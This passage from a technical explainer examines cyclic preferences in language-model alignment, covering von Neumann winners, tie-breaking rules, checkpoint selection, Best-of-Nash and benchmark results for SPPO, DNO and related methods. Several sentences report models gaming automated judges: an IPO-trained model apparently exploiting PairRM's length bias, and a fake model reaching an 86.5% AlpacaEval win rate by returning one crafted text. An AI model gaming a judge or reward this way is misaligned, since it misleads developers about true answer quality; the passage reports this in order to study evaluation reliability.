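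More flexible models predict somewhat better on real data, but none of these tests isolates cycles as the reason. The large advantages appear on data that researchers constructed to contain cycles.

### The experiment that would settle it

To measure cycles in human preferences, researchers would need the same people to compare the same triples of responses repeatedly, in random order. The triples should come from the best responses to each prompt, since a cycle among poor ones doesn't affect the choice of a winner.

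Having each rater repeat the same comparisons would distinguish people with cyclic preferences from people whose rankings change. Suppose a rater prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each 80% of the time. After 20 comparisons of each pair, as in Tversky's experiment, the three win rates should total about 2.4, with a standard error of 0.15. That is clearly above 2, the highest total that changing rankings can produce on average. Weaker cycles would take more repetitions to detect, and raters may remember their earlier answers.

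Pooling the raters' judgments would then show whether the majority preferences form a cycle. This takes many raters, because distinguishing a 55% majority from an even split requires about 400 independent judgments per pair, or 1,200 for the three pairs in a triple. If the majorities in these cycles moved towards even splits as judgments accumulated, a scalar reward would do little harm by omitting the cycles. If individual raters were consistent but their majorities still formed cycles with clear margins, developers would have to choose a rule for resolving them.

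## From a distribution to one answer

Each user receives one response, but the von Neumann winner is a distribution over responses whenever no response beats all the others, and the Copeland rule can leave several responses tied. In either case, developers need a further rule to pick one.

### One draw from the lottery

The natural way to get one answer from a von Neumann winner is to sample from it. Language models already draw each token at random from predicted probabilities, so an ordinary response is one draw from the lottery. But the guarantee holds only on average over many draws. In the even cycle, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one, there is always another response that two thirds of raters would prefer to the one a user receives.

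Many systems don't sample this way. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, and lowering the temperature, a setting that controls randomness, makes likely tokens even likelier. In the even cycle, a tiny training error then determines which of the three responses everyone gets. If that response is A, a rival that always answers C wins 67% of the time.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained copies of a two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model on 2,048 simulated comparisons from an even cycle among three colours. The copy trained with SPO named each colour about 33% of the time, while the copy trained with standard RLHF always named green. Greedy decoding would hide this difference, because the SPO model would then also name a single colour every time.

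A moderately low temperature does part of the same damage. In the earlier example with groups of 40%, 35% and 25%, A beats B with 65% of the vote, B beats C with 75% and C beats A with 60%. A temperature of $T$ raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales:

| Temperature | A | B | C | Win rate of the strongest rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1 (the von Neumann winner)** | 50% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
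| **0.5** | 65.8% | 10.5% | 23.7% | 54% |
| **0 (always the most likely response)** | 100% | 0% | 0% | 60% |

In the table, the temperature applies to whole responses, but real systems apply it to each token, so the result also depends on how the responses are worded. Suppose that in the even cycle B and C start with the same word and A with a different one. At a temperature of 0.5, the shared word's probability rises from 67% to 80%. A's share therefore falls from 33% to 20%, while B and C rise from 33% to 40% each.

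### Several von Neumann winners

If raters split exactly evenly between A and B, and both beat everything else, every mixture of the two is a von Neumann winner. Halpern and colleagues note that the winner is unique for a typical preference matrix. But exact ties do occur in small panels. Ten raters drawn from an evenly divided population split five to five about a quarter of the time.

One way to choose among the winners is to take the mixture with maximum entropy, which spreads probability as evenly as possible and gives A and B half each. Another is to take the winner with the smallest KL divergence from the reference policy. If the reference policy produces A four times as often as B, this rule keeps the ratio and gives A 80%. A third is to solve the regularised game of Munos and colleagues and take the limit of the solution as the KL penalty shrinks to zero.

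The third rule always agrees with the second, which follows from the symmetry of the game. Let $\mu$ be the reference policy, $\pi_\tau$ the solution with penalty $\tau$, and $w$ any von Neumann winner:

1. In the regularised game, $\pi_\tau$ scores at least one half against $w$, so $P(\pi_\tau,w) - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\tau\,\|\,\mu) + \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(w\,\|\,\mu) \geq \tfrac12$.
2. Since $w$ is a von Neumann winner, $P(\pi_\tau,w) \leq \tfrac12$.
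3. Therefore $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\tau\,\|\,\mu) \leq \mathrm{KL}(w\,\|\,\mu)$. The regularised solution is at least as close to the reference policy as any von Neumann winner is.
4. As $\tau$ shrinks to zero, $\pi_\tau$ approaches a von Neumann winner, which must then be the closest one.

Maximum entropy is the special case where the reference policy gives every response the same probability. So choosing among these rules means choosing a reference policy.

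A uniform reference favours answers that can be worded in many ways. If B has two equivalent wordings and A has one, maximum entropy gives each text a probability of one third, so B gets two thirds in total. The actual reference policy avoids this because it divides B's probability between the two wordings, but it favours whatever was common in earlier training. Maura-Rivero and colleagues make a similar complaint about KL penalties in RLHF, which soften the collapse onto one answer only by keeping the model close to a pretrained model that may not be aligned.

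When raters are almost evenly split between two answers, a penalty strong enough to be useful makes the solution favour the one the reference policy prefers. Suppose 51% of raters prefer B to A, and the reference policy gives A a probability of 80%. With $\tau = 0.1$, the solution gives B a probability of about 22%, but with a much weaker penalty, $\tau = 0.001$, it gives B more than 99.9%.

Plain self-play applies none of these rules. If A and B tie but A beats a weak third response by more than B does, A's probability grows relative to B's for as long as the policy still plays the third response. The final probabilities of A and B therefore depend on the path training took.

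### Breaking a Copeland tie

In the example with groups of 40%, 35% and 25%, each response wins one contest, so all three are Copeland winners. Common tie-breaks give different results:

| Tie-break | Result | Win rate of the strongest rival |
|---|---|---|
| **Margins: smallest defeat** | A | 60% (C) |
| **Margins: largest victory** | B | 65% (A) |
| **Borda score** | B | 65% (A) |
| **Leximax Copeland** | Still tied | |
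| **Random** | A, B and C a third each | 53% (B) |
| **For comparison, the von Neumann winner** | A 50%, B 20%, C 30% | 50% |

The Borda scores are 52.5% for A, 55% for B and 42.5% for C. Tie-breaks that use margins bring back information that the Copeland rule was meant to ignore, so the result depends on how well the judge estimates margins.

Leximax Copeland fills the places in a linear ranking in order of Copeland score, and it does not choose between responses with equal scores. It can only exclude a response that no linear reward could rank first, such as a compromise whose features are the average of the others'. Here each of the three responses is the first choice of some raters. If linear rewards describe those raters, any of the three could come first, so the tie remains.

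Breaking the tie at random gives up the Copeland rule's main attraction, its predictable answer, and still does worse against its strongest rival than the von Neumann winner does against its own. Random tie-breaking makes more sense when the developer draws once and then gives everyone the same response.

Wu and colleagues used the Copeland rule to choose prompts and broke ties by average win rate, which is in effect the Borda score. A stated tie-break rule can at least be inspected, unlike the training-data noise that breaks ties in a reward model.

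### Which checkpoint to release

A developer also has to choose among checkpoints, the copies of the model saved during training. The theoretical version of SPO returns a mixture of all the policies, but the practical version returns whichever one did best on validation data. Practical DNO also ends with a single checkpoint. The regret bound covers only the average of the policies, so it does not apply to a single checkpoint.

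Swamy and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot with a cyclic preference, under which an attempt loses to any attempt that ends in the 45-degree slice just ahead of it. By symmetry, the von Neumann winner spreads its final positions evenly around a circle. The robot swept out full circles over the course of training, so on average it matched the von Neumann winner. But a single checkpoint presumably heads for one part of the circle, and would lose to a rival that stops one slice further on.

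Validation can make matters worse when preferences are cyclic, because the best checkpoint depends on the opponent. In the earlier run, where the policy circled for forty rounds, A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, each 80% of the time. The fortieth policy does best of the five listed against a baseline that always answers B, winning about 64% of the time, but a rival that always answers C beats it 59% of the time. The thirtieth policy does best against a baseline that always answers C, but a rival that always answers A beats it 62% of the time. The von Neumann winner would win exactly half its contests against either baseline, so validating against one of them would instead select a policy that happens to exploit that baseline.

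A safer test is to compare the checkpoints with one another and keep the one whose worst result is best. If there were only a few rounds, a developer could also train one more model to imitate responses sampled from all the checkpoints, which approximates the average policy. Averaging the checkpoints' weights would not give the same policy, because a network's output is not a linear function of its weights. Methods whose last policy converges avoid the problem in theory, but mostly under assumptions that language models don't meet.

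### Solving the game when a prompt arrives

*Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, from September 2026, avoids the choice of checkpoint by solving the game among sampled responses. Its main algorithm, Best-of-Nash, works as follows:

1. Sample $N$ responses to the prompt from the reference policy.
2. Ask a preference model for the win probability of each pair.
3. Solve the resulting game by linear programming, which gives a probability for each of the $N$ responses.
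4. Draw one response from this distribution and return it.

The second algorithm, Nash Mirror Descent, replaces step 3 with two-step updates like ONPO's. It starts from equal probabilities and returns the average over all rounds. For 64 responses, about 880 rounds are enough to ensure that no sampled response beats the average more than 51% of the time, according to the preference model. Each round takes little compute because it is only arithmetic on a 64-by-64 table.

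The paper also bounds the win rate of rivals outside the sample. Let $\varepsilon$ be the preference model's root-mean-square error on pairs from the reference policy, and let $C$ be one divided by the probability of the rarest possible response. With enough samples, no rival beats Best-of-Nash more than

$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac32\,\varepsilon\,C$$

of the time. But $C$ is at least as large as the number of possible responses. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the limit is below 100% only if the model has at most six possible responses, so the bound means nothing for ordinary text. The paper proves that no algorithm can improve on this dependence on $\varepsilon C$ in the worst case, so better algorithms alone won't fix it.

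The experiments used 100 prompts from each of three datasets, with an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model as the reference policy and $N = 64$. A separate judge model compared each result with the dataset's own answer, and a draw counted as half a win:

| Dataset | One ordinary sample | Highest Borda score | Best-of-Nash | Nash Mirror Descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **TLDR (summaries)** | 62.9% | 72.5% | 73.5% | 73.1% |
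| **HelpSteer2 (helpfulness)** | 44.1% | 67.9% | 68.8% | 67.8% |
| **UltraFeedback (instructions)** | 23.9% | 45.7% | 48.8% | 46.7% |

Choosing among 64 responses helps a great deal, but solving the game adds little to taking the response with the best average win rate, the Borda winner. The differences of 0.9 to 3.1 points are small for 100 prompts. In 73.8% of the samples, the Borda winner beat every other response, so all the methods had to return it. The remaining 26.2% include cases where a different response was the Condorcet winner, so at most about a quarter of the samples had no Condorcet winner. According to the paper, the agreement is a property of these data, and the Borda rule has no guarantee in the other cases.

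In another test, the researchers trained a reward model and a preference model from the same base model on the same HelpSteer2 pairs. With 128 responses to choose from, Best-of-Nash reached a 68% win rate and the highest-reward response reached 64%. The test had no Borda baseline, so the difference may come from better judgments by the pairwise model rather than from the game. A third test compared Best-of-Nash with Nash-MD fine-tuning on a 0.6-billion-parameter policy. Fine-tuning raised the win rate from 34.2% to 41.5%, while Best-of-Nash reached 50.5% without any training.

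That advantage requires extra computation on every prompt. With $N = 64$, each answer requires 64 responses and 2,016 comparisons, and in the third test the preference model was more than ten times the size of the policy. Running each pair in both orders to cancel position bias would double the number of comparisons. A model like the GPM, which reads each response once, would need only 64 runs. No method of this kind can return a good response that the reference policy never produces.

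### Knockouts and refinement

A knockout tournament needs far fewer comparisons. It compares responses in pairs and drops the loser each time, so 64 responses take only 63 comparisons. If the verdicts match the majority's preferences, a Condorcet winner in the sample always wins. If there isn't one, the winner still comes from the Smith set, because a member can lose only to another member. Within a cycle, the winner depends on the draw. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. If C sits out the first match, A eliminates B and then loses to C. A random draw therefore gives each of the three an equal chance, whatever the margins.

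However, a single wrong verdict can eliminate the best response. If the judge is right 90% of the time in each match, the best of 64 survives all six rounds only 53% of the time. Taking the majority of three independent verdicts raises this to 84% and the total number of comparisons to 189, but repetition doesn't help if the judge makes the same mistake each time. Wu and colleagues suspect that this fragility partly explains why a rival prompt-search method, which immediately discards the loser of each contest, did worse than theirs. On one set of questions, the rival method's prompts averaged 4.50 out of 5 and Wu and colleagues' prompts averaged 4.68. Judges from three other model families also favoured Wu and colleagues' prompts. But the two methods differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of early elimination.

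Refinement, the follower's role in Stackelberg training, requires generating a second answer at inference time but no preference calls. Each successful revision improves the answer if preferences are transitive, but if they form a cycle, successful revisions only move around it. In the example with groups of 40%, 35% and 25%, revising A gives C, which beats A but has a worst win rate of 25%, compared with A's 40%. The revised answer can therefore lose by a wider margin than the original.

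### Random or predictable answers

The basic argument for randomising is that any fixed answer overrides a majority preference somewhere in the cycle. Halpern and colleagues observe that a lottery instead reflects the unresolved disagreement. Swamy and colleagues add that a lottery avoids leaving a large part of the population consistently unhappy.

Randomising does not make people happier on average in the even cycle. If the cycle comes from three equal groups, as in Condorcet's paradox, a fixed answer of A gives one group its first choice, another its second and the third its last. A lottery also gives a third of people each of these on average, but the groups take turns getting their last choice, whereas a fixed answer always gives it to the same group. The lottery is therefore fairer if people ask many such questions, though this advantage is weaker if each person asks only once.

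If each rater's preferences are consistent, a well-chosen fixed answer can lose only by a limited margin in a three-way cycle. The three win rates around the cycle total at most 2, so at least one response loses to the rival that beats it by no more than two to one. Longer cycles can be worse. If five equal groups of raters have rankings that are each shifted by one place, every response has a rival that 80% of raters prefer. But the loss appears only when someone offers that rival, and most users see a single answer.

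When the answer is predictable, a developer can review it in advance and give it to everyone, and users can't keep regenerating it until they get the one they wanted. Sampling answers from the model and then choosing one by a fixed rule such as the Borda score does not make the answer predictable, because a new sample can contain a different winner.

Developers could draw from the lottery once for each prompt and store the result. Everyone who asked the same question would then get the same answer, while across many questions the draws would still favour each group some of the time. A rival chosen using the stored answers could beat them more than half the time, but one chosen without them would win no more than half the time on average. Rewording a question could still change the answer unless the system treated both versions as the same prompt.

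The case for a lottery also depends on what causes the cycle. Sharing out the answers by lottery is defensible when groups of people disagree about a matter of taste. But if the cycle comes from a judge model's factual error, a lottery gives some users a wrong answer without benefiting anyone, and checking the facts would be better than any rule for breaking the cycle.

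## Whether the trained models are better

The remaining dispute is whether dropping the scalar reward produces better models. The clearest tests are small problems where researchers can calculate, or at least recognise, the von Neumann winner and check whether training reaches it. Nobody can calculate it for a language model, so researchers measure how often a judge prefers the model's answers. That figure also depends on the starting model, the training data and the judge's preferences.

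### Small problems with a known answer

In the three-option experiment mentioned earlier, SPO came very close to the von Neumann winner, while the reward-based policy typically ended up always choosing the same option. The comparison is convincing because the two methods differed only in how they calculated the reward. Swamy and colleagues used the same reinforcement learning algorithm and networks of the same size for both, and let both request new comparisons throughout training.

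The preference in the previous section's circling-robot experiment combined a cycle with an ordinary ranking. Between two attempts in the same slice of the circle, the one that ended further from the centre won. The robot also learned to move outward, reaching about 10 units from the centre. The team couldn't calculate the exact von Neumann winner here, so they could only check that the behaviour was qualitatively right.

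In a third test, the agent had to earn as much reward as possible while keeping its total for the final quarter of an attempt below a limit. An agent that earned at a steady rate could collect at most four times the limit, so a higher total meant that it had learned to hold back at the end. SPO consistently exceeded four times the limit, and the reward-based method often didn't. But this is not evidence for the von Neumann winner, because a single score for the whole attempt could also have expressed the rule. The reward model had no direct way to express it because it scored each moment separately. Reward models for text score the whole response, so they don't have this weakness.

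The reward-based method's advantage on some tasks with noisy labels, described earlier, is a concern for language models, because their judges are often inconsistent.

Wang and colleagues used Kuhn poker, a three-card game with a known equilibrium, to check whether self-play ends near that equilibrium. With standard deep reinforcement learning methods, the last policy converged poorly even in this small game.

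### Scores for language models

Munos and colleagues tested Nash-MD on summarisation in 2023. According to Zeng and colleagues, one version won 59.8% of comparisons with a model trained by standard RLHF. No model beats a von Neumann winner more than half the time, so the RLHF model was not a von Neumann winner under the preferences of the judge used in those comparisons. But its loss need not be due to cyclic preferences, since a poorly optimised RLHF model would also lose.

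Gaps of nearly this size also appear between methods that both assume a scalar reward. Zeng and colleagues cite a dialogue test in which GPT-4 preferred the PPO-trained model's answers 42% of the time, preferred the DPO-trained model's answers 30% of the time, and called the rest ties. If a tie counts as half a win, PPO's win rate was 56%.

Most later teams report scores on AlpacaEval 2.0. In its standard form, GPT-4 Turbo is the judge and also wrote the baseline answers. These are length-controlled win rates in that form:

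| Method | Starting model | Source of training preferences | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SPPO (2024)** | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | PairRM | 28.5% |
| **DNO (2024)** | A 7-billion-parameter model | GPT-4 Turbo | 33% |
| **SPPO (2024)** | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | PairRM | 38.8% |
| **S-SPPO (2026)** | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | PairRM, corrected for similar answers | 41.0% |
| **INPO (2024)** | Llama-3-8B after supervised fine-tuning | An open-weight preference model | 42.6% |
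| **SimPO (2024)** | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | A fixed preference dataset | 44.7% |

The figures for DNO, INPO and SimPO are the ones Tsai and colleagues quote. SPPO's two scores differ by 10 points because Llama started higher than Mistral (22.9% against 17.1%) and also improved more.

SimPO, a relative of DPO, has the highest score in the table, even though it assumes a scalar reward and so can't represent a cycle of preferences. A score of around 40% is therefore not evidence for training towards the von Neumann winner. Separate teams trained these models, so the table doesn't show that SimPO is the better method.

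Zhang and colleagues report that ONPO, their optimistic method, improved on the strongest competing method's AlpacaEval score by 21.2% with Mistral-Instruct and by 9.9% with Llama-3-8B. These are relative improvements, so if the competing method had scored 40%, a 9.9% improvement would add about 4 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues compared ONPO with what they describe as other methods for general preferences, so the result is better evidence about which self-play method to use than about whether to use one.

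A von Neumann winner under the benchmark's judge would win at least half its contests against any rival, including GPT-4 Turbo, but every score in the table is below 50%. This is expected, because the teams trained with other judges, and a small model may be unable to write answers as good as GPT-4 Turbo's. Even a score above 50% wouldn't show that a model is a von Neumann winner, because AlpacaEval uses only one opponent.

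### SPPO and iterative DPO under the same conditions

Wu and colleagues provide a more useful comparison because they also trained models with DPO and IPO. All three methods started from the same Mistral model and used the same 60,000 prompts over three rounds, with PairRM as the judge. The team also chose each method's settings with the same validation test. These are the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval:

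| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Final average length, in characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SPPO** | 24.8% | 26.9% | 28.5% | 2,163 |
| **Iterative DPO** | 23.8% | 24.2% | 22.3% | 2,189 |
| **Iterative IPO** | 23.8% | 21.1% | 20.1% | 2,760 |

(The paper's text gives IPO a rate of 25.45%, which doesn't match its table but is still about three points below SPPO.)

SPPO did best, but targeting the von Neumann winner may not be the reason. Wu and colleagues point out that iterative IPO is also designed to reach the equilibrium of the preference game, and it gained much less. The form of the loss function therefore seems to matter at least as much as the target.

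Another of the team's experiments suggests the same thing. SPPO normally estimates a response's win rate from five samples, but here the team used only the comparison between the best and worst of the five. The trained model's win rate was 28.3%, almost the same as with the usual method. PairRM still used all five samples to choose the best and worst, but the more precise win-rate estimate that the theory relies on made little difference.

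The team also used PairRM to compare the trained models directly. In the third round, it preferred the IPO model to the SPPO model. PairRM's preferences defined the game that SPPO was trained to solve, so the SPPO model was not that game's von Neumann winner. Wu and colleagues think the IPO model was exploiting PairRM's bias towards long answers, which is plausible given the lengths in the table. If so, SPPO's higher AlpacaEval score came partly from fitting PairRM's preferences less closely.

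SPPO's lead also depends on who ran DPO. The company Snorkel AI had released a model trained with three rounds of DPO from the same starting model, also with PairRM as the judge. These are the scores of the final models:

| Benchmark | Starting model | DPO, same team as SPPO | DPO, Snorkel AI | SPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AlpacaEval, length-controlled** | 17.1% | 22.3% | 26.4% | 28.5% |
| **Arena-Hard** | 12.6% | Not reported | 20.7% | 23.3% |
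| **MT-Bench, out of 10** | 7.51 | 7.09 | 7.58 | 7.59 |
| **Average on six tests with known answers** | 65.7% | 64.5% | 66.3% | 66.4% |

Snorkel AI's model almost ties with SPPO on the last two benchmarks. On AlpacaEval, it trails SPPO by 2.1 points and leads Wu and colleagues' own best DPO result by about the same margin. So how a team runs DPO can matter as much as the choice between DPO and SPPO.

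The six tests with known answers don't depend on a judge's preferences. On these, the SPPO model averages 1.9 points more than the same team's DPO model, and nearly all of this lead comes from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The starting model solved 41.9% of them, the SPPO model 42.7% and the DPO model only 32.3%. Preferences between right and wrong answers shouldn't form cycles, so SPPO's game formulation probably doesn't explain the lead. A more likely explanation may be that the SPPO loss, unlike DPO's, penalises lowering the probability of both responses in a pair, but the team didn't test this.

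### The re-implementation of DNO

Tsai and colleagues ran practical DNO on two open models in 2024 and published the results in 2026. GPT-4o had four roles. It supplied a teacher's answer to each training prompt, scored all the candidate answers, judged the final evaluation and wrote the baseline answers. These are the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts:

| | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 |
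|---|---|---|
| **Before training** | 31.7% | 6.8% |
| **DNO, round 1** | 39.0% | 9.9% |
| **DNO, round 2** | 41.6% | 13.6% |
| **DNO, round 3** | 45.3% | 18.4% |
| **DPO on a fixed dataset** | 37.0% | 7.1% |
| **Supervised fine-tuning** | 33.7% | 5.4% |
| **A larger model of the same family** | 41.4% (Llama 3.1 70B) | 23.1% (Mixtral 8x7B) |

The judge and the baseline differ from the standard ones, so these figures can't be compared with the earlier scores. Within the table, DNO improved both models in every round and beat the fixed-dataset methods. The trained Llama model also scored above one with nearly nine times as many parameters. This is weaker evidence than it seems because, as Tsai and colleagues point out, SimPO had also put an 8-billion-parameter Llama model above the 70-billion-parameter version.

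The team also used an older model, GPT-4-0613, as the baseline. The Llama model's win rate rose from 49.6% to 70.2%, but DPO on the fixed dataset reached 66.4%, higher than DNO's first two rounds. The Mistral model rose from 18.4% to 38.2%, slightly below its second-round score of 38.7%. Each result comes from one training run, so the variation between runs is unknown.

The Llama model scored 31.3% after training with SPPO and 29.9% after training with online DPO, both just below its score before training. The team tuned only the learning rate, choosing between two values, and drew no conclusion about either method. This caution is sensible, because the choice of learning rate changed results by 5 to 10 points in their experiments, and Wu and colleagues had improved a similar Llama model by 16 points with SPPO.

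Tsai and colleagues removed parts of DNO in separate runs on the Llama model to find out what makes it work. One of the removed parts, which they call look-back, reuses some preference pairs from earlier rounds.

| Version | Length-controlled win rate | Uncorrected win rate | Average length, in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Full DNO** | 43.9% | 41.8% | 5,324 |
| **No teacher's answers** | 37.0% | 40.9% | 2,648 |
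| **Teacher's answer always marked as the winner** | 35.2% | 42.0% | 3,207 |
| **Only pairs that the teacher's answer won** | 38.0% | 38.6% | 4,802 |
| **No look-back** | 35.0% | 41.6% | 2,489 |

Each change lowered the score by 6 to 9 points. The version without look-back also started from a different checkpoint, and it finished 10 points below a full run from that checkpoint. The two versions that never ranked the model's own answer above the teacher's did worse than the full procedure, perhaps because the model's answers were often better by the later rounds.

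However, three of the four reduced versions have uncorrected win rates within a point of full DNO's, so their losses appear only after the correction for length. The correction is meant to offset the judge's bias towards long answers, but it raised the score of the version with the longest answers by 2.1 points and lowered the score of the version with the shortest by 6.6. A few extremely long outputs may have distorted it. In the main Llama run, about 5% of answers reached or nearly reached the length limit, and Tsai and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't validated the correction for answers this long.

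The losses are also about as large as the differences between runs of the full procedure. DNO with the standard settings scored 45.3% in the main run, 43.9% in the runs above and 37.7% in a third set of runs, which used different scripts and limited the number of training steps.

The team varied the number of responses that the model generates for each prompt. With five responses, nearly half of the 68,524 training pairs compared two of the model's own responses. With one response, there were only 6,733 pairs, and all of them compared the model's response with GPT-4o's. The final win rate was 43.9% with five responses and 44.9% with one, so comparing the model's own responses with each other, as self-play does, made no visible contribution.

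### When the teacher is also the judge

In the main DNO runs, a model could raise its score by giving better answers or by writing more like GPT-4o. Tsai and colleagues cite a study of this problem, known as preference leakage, which measured how much a judge favours models trained on data from a related model. The average leakage score was about 24% when the same model generated the data and judged the answers, and 3% to 9% when two different models from the same family did so. These figures come from other experiments, so they can't be used to correct DNO's scores.

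As a partial check, the team replaced GPT-4o as the scorer of training answers with a larger open model from the same family as the model being trained. The Llama model reached 40.1%, retaining 62% of the original gain, and the Mistral model reached 16.3%, retaining 82%, so scoring doesn't require GPT-4o. The smaller gains could mean that GPT-4o scores more accurately, or that as a judge it favours models trained on its own scores. GPT-4o was still the judge in this test, and the team had not recorded which model supplied the teacher's answers.

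SPPO is less exposed to this problem. PairRM, a small model trained on human preferences, judged the training answers, and GPT-4 Turbo judged the evaluation answers. The training data included no answers from GPT-4 Turbo.

Another problem is that DNO's training scores had no explicit control for length, and the Mistral model's average answer grew from 1,375 to 7,506 characters. Judges can also make much worse mistakes. Tsai and colleagues cite an experiment in which a fake model achieved a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval by returning the same specially written text to every prompt. A high win rate alone is therefore weak evidence of good answers, though the experiment doesn't show that DNO's models exploit the judge. Human raters could provide an independent check, but neither the SPPO nor the DNO evaluation used any.

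### Fresh data, a stronger teacher or the game itself

SPPO, INPO and DNO all have the model generate new answers as it improves, which may account for much of their advantage over DPO on a fixed dataset. Tsai and colleagues cite work from 2024 that identified sampling from the current policy as the deciding factor in why online training does better than offline training. In work from 2025, refreshing the samples every few updates did about as well as refreshing them continuously, and much better than never refreshing them. A method can refresh its samples and still use a scalar reward, as iterative DPO does.

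The gains may also come from using a stronger teacher. Earlier research on training with AI feedback, which the DNO team also cites, found that much of the apparent benefit came from using a stronger model to give feedback than to supply the initial training answers. In that study, fine-tuning directly on GPT-4's answers worked better than the feedback methods. In the DNO experiments, removing the teacher's answers lowered the score to 37.0%, the same as DPO on a fixed dataset. This is only weak evidence that fresh samples alone add little, because the two runs used different data and amounts of training.

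Tsai and colleagues propose two runs to separate these effects. The first would give DPO on the fixed dataset the same amount of training as DNO. The second would train DPO on the pairs from DNO's first round, with the same starting model and number of updates, to see whether generating new answers in later rounds helps. Neither run would test the value of aiming for the von Neumann winner, because practical DNO is a form of iterative DPO.

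Experiments that keep the data and the judge fixed come closer to isolating the effect of the game. In the Best-of-Nash experiment from the previous section, solving the game did little better than choosing the Borda winner from the same responses. In the PROSPER experiments, which kept the training prompts and the judge fixed, training against an adaptive worst-case opponent instead of the reference policy raised scores on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval by 1.6 to 4.2 points. This gives some support to playing against an adaptive opponent, but PROSPER seeks a Blackwell winner over several criteria, not a von Neumann winner.

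None of these language-model experiments measured results separately on prompts where the judge's preferences form a cycle. A useful test would train two copies of a model on the same fresh answers with the same judge. One copy's reward would be its win rate against the current policy, and the other's would be its win rate against a fixed set of answers. If the game formulation matters, the first copy should do better against its strongest rival than the second does against its own on prompts with cycles, and the two should perform similarly on other prompts.

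### What developers use

Released models show some of the methods that developers have chosen. Zhang and colleagues name InstructGPT and Claude as successful uses of RLHF, although they cite 2022 papers for both. Snorkel AI's model used iterative DPO. The SPPO team released models and code that other researchers have since used for comparison, but a research release doesn't show that a developer has chosen the method for a product. Outsiders cannot easily tell how far commercial developers have adopted self-play against a preference model, because developers need not publish their training methods.

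For mathematics and programming, developers can often train models without preferences. Zeng and colleagues describe how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 partly with automatic checks of whether an answer was correct. One reproduction of R1 gave 2 points for a fully correct answer, −1.5 for one that didn't fully match and −2 for a missing or unreadable one. It also added or subtracted a point for the format. Such a score ranks all answers consistently, so there are no cycles that would require a game-based method.

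Training on automatic checks alone led an early version of R1 to mix languages within its answers. DeepSeek therefore added later stages of supervised fine-tuning and preference-based training to improve the model's writing. Cyclic preferences are more likely to matter in judging writing, because people can reasonably disagree about which of two correct answers reads better.
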